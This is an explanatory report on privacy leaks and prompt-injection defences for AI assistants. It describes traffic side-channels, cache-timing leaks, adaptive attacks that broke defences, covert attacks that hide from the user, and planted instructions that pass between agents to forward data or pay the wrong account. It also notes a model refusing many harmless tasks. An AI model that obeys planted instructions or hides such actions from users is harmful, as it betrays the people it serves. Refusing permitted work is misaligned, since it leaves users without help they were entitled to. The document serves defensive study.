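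| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk.

Microsoft says in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the study, that padding on Azure reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. This is plausible even though the score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, because precision on rare topics drops much faster than the score. In the main test, no model with a score below 94% had an estimated precision above 4% when the classifier had to find 10% of the targets. However, the researchers give no precision figure for padded traffic.

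A provider's fix may also fail to protect people who use the chatbots that many companies build on its model. The provider sends protected data to the company's server, but the server may then pass the reply to the user's browser one token at a time, without padding. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common set-ups and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large vendors such as OpenAI and Google run themselves.

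They then tested how well a classifier could identify which of ten topics a medical conversation covered. It was right 73.0% of the time on traffic from GPT-4o's own developer service, and 92.0% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on a GPT model with a common web toolkit. Choosing among ten known topics is much easier than finding one rare topic, but the comparison shows that companies need to pad or batch their own chatbots' traffic. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that this requires custom changes to the software at both ends, and that popular toolkits don't support it.

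A VPN routes a user's traffic through another company's servers, which hides it from the local network but lets the VPN company observe it. Where the service allows it, a user can also turn off streaming and wait for the complete reply.

### The sites a research agent visits

A research agent answers a question by searching the web and reading many pages. Some people run one on their own computer to keep their work private. The agent then contacts each website directly, and although encryption hides the contents of the pages, someone watching the network traffic can usually see the domain names. A question about depression might lead the agent to the websites of clinics, support forums and medical sites.

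Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested whether an observer could infer the question given to a research agent from the domains it visits. They ran an open-source agent, GPT Researcher, on questions from public test collections, and it visited 65 to 78 domains per question on average. They then gave GPT-4o five example questions, each with its list of visited domains, and had it guess the question behind a new list.

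Another model compared the guesses with the real questions on a scale from 0 to 1. On the main set of 20 test questions, the guesses scored 0.77 for matching the purpose of the question and 0.52 for matching its subjects. The observer therefore often learned what kind of help the user wanted, but was less reliable on the details. The purpose score overstates the attack's success, because guesses still scored 0.345 when the observer could see only 2% of the domains. Two other agents revealed less, with purpose scores of 0.54 and 0.565.

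Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of research by invented people and had a model infer 32 personal traits from the domains. For most people, it inferred 12 to 14 traits with a similarity above 0.7, and for some as many as 19. Health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90) scored highest. However, most Americans have insurance and are not veterans, so someone who had seen no traffic could also guess these traits well.

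One defence is to run decoy questions alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. The agent has to research every decoy too, so five decoys mean roughly six times the work. With five decoys, mixing all the domains in random order raised the score to 0.65, although it should have confused the observer further.

Visiting fewer sites looks like a better trade-off. Visiting only 10% of the domains lowered the score for purpose to 0.61, about the same as with one decoy, and hardly changed a language model's rating of the finished report (8.54, compared with 8.55). At 2%, the rating dropped to 7.65. Jeong and colleagues consider a VPN or an anonymity network the only robust protection.

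An agent that runs on a provider's servers hides the sites it visits from the user's local network, but its traffic with the user still has recognisable patterns, because searching the web, drawing a picture and running code each produce different bursts and pauses. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) correctly identified which of 50 agents a person was using in 86.7% of cases. They then used the mix of agents that each of 49 real users preferred to make three guesses at that user's occupational group, out of 12. The correct group was among the three guesses for 69.1% of the users.

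In their 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues observed teams of agents calling a model. Their classifier identified which of ten types of task the agents were doing, such as contract analysis or fixing software bugs, up to 90.7% of the time. All the agents ran on the same small model, so differences between models could not have helped the classifier.

### Faster answers from a shared cache

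An attacker who is an ordinary customer can also learn about other people's prompts by timing the service's answers. A model has to process the entire prompt before it can reply, and many providers cache the results. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse the cached results, and the first token of the reply arrives sooner.

If all customers share one cache, a fast answer can show that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker could use this to check whether another customer had submitted a particular long document, but would need to know everything that came before it in the prompt, including any instructions from the app's developer. Some systems also cache by meaning, so a similar question can produce a fast answer.

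In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and compared its response time with that of entirely new prompts. They repeated this 250 times and counted a difference only if the odds of it arising by chance were below one in 100 million.

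Seven providers shared a cache between unrelated customers. Two of them, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, did so only for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer's organisation. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results.

The leak was hard to exploit. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts token by token, because they could not reliably detect one extra matching token and a single wrong guess invalidated every later one. Each attempt also cached the attacker's guess, which made repeat measurements unreliable. Detection was much less accurate for prompts well below 1,000 tokens. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) adds that the signal's strength depends on model size, hardware and how busy the service is.

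A newer audit, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), found that a middleman can undo the providers' fixes. It tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between customers who contacted them directly. But many developers reach these providers through OpenRouter, which by default forwards everyone's requests under its own account, so all its customers look like one organisation to the provider.

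Through OpenRouter, Fahey found clear cache sharing between customers at Groq and Fireworks. Detecting it at Groq required no timing measurements, because the service reported how many tokens came from the cache. Fahey also counts OpenAI, but only 4.8% of requests there hit another customer's cache, far below the study's 50% threshold for that kind of evidence. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts, though this means losing some of OpenRouter's convenience and pricing benefits. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after receiving access.

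A separate cache for each user prevents leaks between users, but it can increase costs. OpenAI charges 90% less for cached tokens on its GPT-5 models. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the savings, since strangers rarely send the same long text. *Mirage* (2026) gives more weight to the lost savings. Both can be right, because users of the same app all send its developer's instructions, which may be long. The provider could instead delay cached answers until they take as long as uncached ones, but users would then lose the speed of caching.

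### What search providers and plugin makers receive anyway

The assistant sends queries to its search provider in readable form, so the provider doesn't have to infer their content from packet sizes. Microsoft's documentation gives an example in which a Copilot user asks about a company's clean energy announcements and refers to an internal document. Copilot reads the document, identifies "clean energy policy" as a major theme and adds those words to its Bing query. Bing doesn't receive the document, but it does receive one of its themes. In an older example from Microsoft, a user asks what public information exists about "my manager", and Copilot looks up the manager's name in company data and sends it to Bing.

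Microsoft removes the user's and the company's identifiers from these queries. Microsoft also says it avoids sending the full prompt unless the prompt is very short, and that its contract terms forbid using the queries for advertising or for training foundation models. As with OpenAI's queries, any names or plans in a query still reach the search provider.

Queries that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a shop called Lee's Market. It then finds the answer, 15%, in an internal document and uses that number in its next web search. Someone who saw all three queries could work out the growth figure, although no single query states it.

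The team built 1,001 research tasks from synthetic company documents and public web pages. An AI agent worked on the tasks, and a second model tried to infer private facts from the agent's web queries alone. When the agent used a small Qwen model, the second model got at least one fact fully or partly right in 34.0% of tasks. Ordinary research probably leaks less, because the team designed the tasks so that private answers led to web searches.

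Telling agents to protect private information helped some models but not others. Training the Qwen model only to answer better made it leak more. Training that also penalised queries that revealed private information reduced leakage to 6.5%, and the share of correct answers still rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. A company can use this protection only if it can train its own model.

A proxy is easier to set up and hides who is searching. If it mixes many customers' searches, the provider may also find it harder to tell which ones belong together. However, a query that names Lee's Market still identifies the company. Decoy searches might help with that, but Jeong's team tested them only against a network observer.

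It is harder to hide information from plugin makers, who receive whatever the model sends. A proxy can't hide the user's identity from a plugin that works in the user's account, because the plugin has to know whose account it is. For a confidential project, the safest choice is to switch off web search and outside plugins, though answers will then draw only on the company's own files and what the model learned in training.

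## Training and filtering models to ignore planted instructions

So that people can keep using web search and plugins, developers have looked for ways to make models ignore any instructions in text written by strangers. Some mark the text or train the model to distrust it, while others have a separate program screen it first. Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 of them with attacks tailored to each one, and broke all 12.

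### How the defences work

The simplest defence, spotlighting, marks outside text. The software puts special characters around or between the words of a retrieved email, for example, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything marked this way. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so it is the last thing the model reads. Neither method requires training, but the model can still ignore the marks and the warning, because they are only more text in its context.

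Developers can also train a model to rank sources of instructions. In the scheme that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a tool result. The training includes conversations in which a lower-ranking source contradicts a higher one, and favours replies that follow the higher one. The method relies on role labels, which Ye and colleagues found to be a weak signal.

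SecAlign trains a model on pairs of replies. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells the assistant to forward a file. The good reply is the summary, and the bad reply obeys the email. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely than before and the bad one less likely. StruQ, an earlier method, trained only on the good replies.

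Detectors are separate, usually small models that screen incoming text, as Microsoft's classifiers do for Copilot. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard all learned from a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. A company can put a detector in front of any model without changing the model.

Two other defences depend on the attacker not knowing a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user's request.

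### What AgentDojo counts

AgentDojo, a widely used test from 2024, simulates an agent with tools for office work, Slack messages, travel booking or banking. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask what they spent in March, while one of the transaction records contains an instruction to change the user's password. Software then measures how often the agent carries out the attacker's task (the attack success rate) and how often it completes the user's task (the utility). Both measures are needed because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the agent useless.

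AgentDojo comes with fixed attack texts, so a defence tuned to stop them can still fail against a real attacker, who can keep changing the text until it gets past.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attackers who could adapt to them. In the main automated attack, a language model wrote planted texts, software tried them on the defended agent, and a second model scored how close each text came to succeeding. The first model used the results to write better versions, with up to 800 tries per case. The researchers ran this attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. Against some other defences, they used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model itself on what works. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

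The table shows results for seven defences on two models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard text.

| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
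| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A designer who tested a new defence only on this model and with this text would have reported perfect protection even if the defence did nothing.

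Training did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained with SecAlign's method, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adding one of the four detectors to Meta SecAlign still left success rates of 64% to 95%. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, and so did Data Sentinel, whose designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The other two defences target jailbreaking, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. Most of the attempts against the trained models imitated the developer's instructions, so training had not enabled the models to distinguish text by its source.

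Human contestants did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Individual attempts often failed, though. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is a large improvement against an attacker who gets one try, but the contestants could try repeatedly.

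Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers could watch how the agent responded, and the automated search also received the detectors' confidence scores. A company's private agent would be harder to practise on, but anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, and Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard are free to download. When the search succeeded, it typically took only 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence.

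Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen cases.

### Why detectors raise so many false alarms

Protect AI's detector and PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. In Nasr and colleagues' results, PromptGuard lowered task completion by only two percentage points, although they write that all the detectors substantially harmed usefulness. PromptGuard also did almost nothing against the fixed attack, which suggests it rarely flagged anything.

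Detectors face a harder problem in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose one web page in 100,000 is hostile, which is close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found. A detector catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 pages, it produces:

- correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is right. Catching every hostile page would barely change this, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless pages. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless page in 100,000.

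It is impractical for a security team to review 1,000 alarms to find one attack. The software could drop every flagged page automatically, which may be acceptable when an assistant is summarising search results and has other pages to use. But an agent that reads 50 harmless texts during a task has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of losing at least one, and it might be the one the user needed. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, particularly those that read like normal business email, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft's classifiers missed.

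### Training against attacks that keep changing

Some designers have responded to these results by changing the attacks during training. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), who cite the work of Nasr's team in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the malicious action looked like part of a normal workflow and came several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the tool involved the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta SecAlign, from 15% to 33% against PIGuard, and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a newer guardrail.

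The CoDeL defence trains a model in rounds. In each round, a search program looks for attacks that still work on the current model, favouring those where the agent behaves normally for longest before going wrong. The model then trains on these failures, so many of the attacks stop working and the program has to find new ones.

The training scores each step for safety and progress. The agent earns 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for obeying one. It earns 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step. It therefore gets 3.2 points if it refuses an attack and continues the task, but −0.5 if it refuses and wastes the step. This discourages the model from becoming safe by refusing to do anything.

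CoDeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. During attacks, the agent still completed 83.1% of its users' tasks, compared with 60.2% with the best competing defence. These results come from CoDeL's own designers, just as the 2% for Meta SecAlign came from its designers. It would be a much stronger test if outside attackers studied CoDeL and revised their texts to get past it.

OpenAI uses a similar approach in its products. In December 2025 it gave the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas a model trained against new attacks it had found in its own testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). It has also built GPT-Red, a model that learned through self-play to find prompt injections. A large developer can repeat this work for every release, whereas a downloaded detector is based on the attacks its makers knew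 about at the time.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the answer

AgentDojo's attack success rate counts all successful attacks equally, whether or not the user could notice them. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call an attack covert if the agent's final answer does not reveal it. They used all 949 task pairs in the current version of AgentDojo (560 for office work, 144 for banking, 140 for travel and 105 for Slack). GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of people and another model.

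Lee and colleagues first examined 2,087 successful attacks that used existing methods. In 71% of the cases where the agent's answer revealed the attack, the agent had stopped after the attacker's task, while in 68% of the cases where the answer didn't reveal it, the agent had returned to the user's task before answering. They explain that the final answer tends to describe whatever the agent did last.

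They then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task. Without a defence, it succeeded in 32% to 55% of the pairs, depending on the model, and 47% to 80% of these successes were covert. As in Lan and colleagues' experiment, checking only the answers would miss the covert attacks.

Marking the outside text made little difference to the attack success rate. Protect AI's detector lowered it to between 7% and 12%. Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's request, lowered it to between 4% and 20%.

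With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, attacks got past this detector 7.5% of the time in Lee's test but 94% of the time in the test by Nasr and colleagues. Nasr's team used fewer task pairs and left out some of the attacker's goals for this detector, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Lee's attack used a standard template, while Nasr's kept revising its text until something worked.

### What the developers report

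Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The table gives some of the 2026 figures, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | What the test covered | Attempts | Attack success rate |
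|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with added safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
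| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in web pages, email, files and tool results | – | 3.77% on average |

All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the figures don't show how well the newest models resist attacks. Some releases do appear to improve on earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most in coding, computer use and browsing. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card for the model of the same name, describes the model as more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

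The number of attempts can change a figure completely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, the same formula gives 98% after 20 tries, but the success rate against Opus 4.6 had reached only 78.6% after 200. Apparently, nearly every planted text failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. The formula therefore tends to overstate how fast an attacker succeeds, but the single-attempt rate still greatly understates the risk from someone who keeps trying.

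This also makes it hard to compare developers. OpenAI's 3.77% looks close to Anthropic's 2.0%, but OpenAI's figure is an average over attack attempts, and Anthropic's is the rate after 15 tries. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate per attempt would mean about a 44% chance of at least one success in 15. The two companies also used different attacks and tasks, so these numbers can't be used to rank their models. OpenAI also reports a rate of about 0.05% for Sol, but that covers direct attacks by the user, not instructions in retrieved material.

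Comparisons between models from the same developer can mislead too. In coding, Opus 4.8 appears to do worse than the older Opus 4.6, but Anthropic may have used a stronger attack for the later test, or the two figures may measure different things. In web browsing, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

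A test that gives every model the same tasks is more useful for choosing between developers. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6% for Kimi K2.5, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These companies have all released newer models since, so the order may have changed.

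### Where training and filters help

Training and filters work best against attackers who make little effort, such as those behind most of the planted instructions on the public web. A detector can also block known attack texts using few resources, as long as its false alarms don't disrupt ordinary work. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried but still consider detectors useful for blocking known attacks.

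These defences mainly increase the number of attempts a determined attacker needs. This helps if the attacker has to make those attempts on the company's own systems, where repeated failures can alert the security team, but much less if the attacker can practise elsewhere first.

A company should prefer a model that resists attacks well, but it should not use a low attack success rate to justify giving an assistant more power. Suppose a bank's assistant can make payments, and planted texts succeed in 2% of test scenarios. All the customers use the same assistant, so a text that works on the attacker's own account will probably work on many of theirs, and the attack could affect more than 2% of customers.

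## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Because filters and training sometimes fail, some designs assume that the model will occasionally follow the wrong instructions, and restrict what it can do when that happens.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues for limiting what a misled assistant can do because language models lack a boundary between instructions and data, and training, filters and special marks only try to imitate one. In his view, an attacker who misleads a model can use whatever tools it has, so developers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

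In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they themselves lack. Developers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that developers should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use of a language model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't settle which actions the agent is authorised to take there. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can read the user's email, but this doesn't mean it should forward that email to a stranger.

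Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say prompt injection can be fixed, according to mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on a policy from Meta. The commentary also quotes Meta's view that prompt injection is a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of language models. Without an internal boundary, protection cannot be guaranteed, but the failure rate could still be very low. Companies accept a similar risk when they let employees handle email, even though scammers sometimes fool them. Future models might also be built differently, and David C does not claim certainty.

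Test results can understate the risk of attack. In *The Devil in the Context* (2026), an agent running on a recent model resisted every attack selected from an existing test, but 17.5% of the new attacks the researchers generated succeeded against the same agent without a defence.

Limits on what an assistant can do are justified even if prompt injection can eventually be solved, because nobody can reliably prevent it today and one successful attack could do serious harm. Limits also help when a model makes a mistake with no attacker involved.

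David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The principle comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This is safe but very restrictive, because the assistant could no longer open the user's files. CaMeL avoids some of that restriction by dividing the work between two models.

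### How CaMeL handles one request

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025). CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's notes. The first model, the planner, sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

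```
notes   = open_file("Bob's notes")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes)
report  = open_file("Report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The second model, the reader, has no tools. It receives the notes and must return text formatted as an email address. The program stores the answer without showing it to the planner.

Suppose an attacker has added to the notes an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox. The planner never receives this instruction, and the program has no step that forwards a mailbox. The reader does receive it, but can't send anything. However, the attacker's text could still make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would have sent the report to that address.

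CaMeL deals with this by having the software that runs the program label each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address carries the label of the notes, because the reader found it there. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a policy that always lets the assistant read email but lets it send email only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already on the user's list of trusted contacts, the assistant sends the report. If not, the software can ask the user to approve sending it.

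The split can also improve privacy. The reader's job is easier than the planner's, so a company could use a small model as the reader and run it on its own computers. The planner's provider would then never see the notes.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of tool calls are possible. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, provided the software works correctly. The policies add a second guarantee about where data may go.

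Neither guarantee ensures that the content is true. If the notes contain a wrong address for Bob and the policy treats the notes as trusted, the report goes to the wrong person. The reader can also produce a false summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that contains an instruction to return an empty summary.

An attacker may also find a harmful branch already in the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs contain branches for many situations, and a fake button can lead the agent down a dangerous one. The researchers call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that protecting the plan does not prevent these attacks, and proposes adding constraints to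 individual branches.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent then pasted the resulting summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated this request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its planner read the planted text and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

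The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, such as "send the attached text to Julie", and the software keeps anything from a tool result out of that instruction.

Programming errors are another risk. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that CaMeL's software can miss dependencies. For example, if a program sets a value to "yes" only when the notes contain a certain word, the value depends on the notes, but CaMeL may still label it as trusted.

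### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on newer models than the original study used, in a version of the AgentDojo test where teams of agents share the work. The table shows their results for 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases per model. Each agent used CaMeL on its own, without the fix for teams and without policies on data.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
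|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another, as in the Slack experiment. The fix for teams stopped them, but GPT-5.5 then completed only 66.0% of tasks and GPT-4.1 only 24.7%.

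With CaMeL, the two strongest models lost far fewer tasks than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably because they write better programs. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect it was reacting to a well-known security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. But on a separate test of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 dropped from 88.4% to 67.0%, so even a strong model can lose many tasks.

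GPT-5.5 seems to gain nothing from CaMeL in this table because the attacks never worked on it, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, since the attacks were not adapted to the model. CaMeL is more useful against an attacker who keeps revising the text, because no wording can add a step to the plan.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write its program before it sees any data. If a user asks an assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, the tools it will need depend on what is in the list, which the planner hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their tools as they go. The planner also needs a description of the form each tool's results will take, so Peters-Gill's team had to add this to every tool description.

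Other teams found larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. In *The Devil in the Context*, CaMeL reduced the success rate of the paper's new attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. The developers of a rival defence have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and the teams used different models and settings, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what a well-built product could achieve. In both papers, however, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but left many useful tasks incomplete.

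CaMeL also uses more computation. In a test with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence.

### How Microsoft's FIDES uses labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES, which also labels data but lets the agent plan one step at a time. This approach is known as information-flow control. Each piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either one was, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

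readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A policy can then stop the agent from emailing the summary to Ana. Another policy blocks consequential actions, such as payments, once untrusted text could have influenced the agent's decision to take them.

With an ordinary agent, the second policy would block almost everything once the agent had read one email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context and puts a placeholder there instead. If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a second model that has no tools and returns its answer in a restricted form.

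For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. CaMeL's program would have to cover both answers from the start, whereas FIDES can plan its next step after learning the answer.

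FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were switched on. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open untrusted text and act on it. Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, such as one in which the policy had blocked the action.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies when both ran on GPT-4o. However, the policies reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over AgentDojo's four areas, a basic agent without policies completed about 84% of tasks, and FIDES with policies completed about 50%. Many banking tasks failed because the user wanted the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it said, which FIDES is designed to block. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, made better use of the system and completed more tasks.

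The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either label more fields as untrusted, leaving the assistant able to complete fewer tasks, or accept more risk.

### The right action with the wrong recipient

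Many defences look for actions the user did not request. But an attacker can keep the requested action and change one detail, for instance by putting a different account number in a transaction note so that the agent pays the wrong person. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this parameter poisoning and introduces a test with 144 cases. The table shows the results for agents running on Qwen3.6-27B.

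| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 93.1% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| MELON | 86.8% | 79.2% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.8% | 0.7% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 9.0% |

AuthorityFlow, the team's own defence, uses the user's request to work out which sources may determine which details. For example, it might let a saved payee record, but not a customer review, set an account number. Before each tool call, it traces every important detail to its source and blocks the call if that source wasn't allowed to determine that detail.

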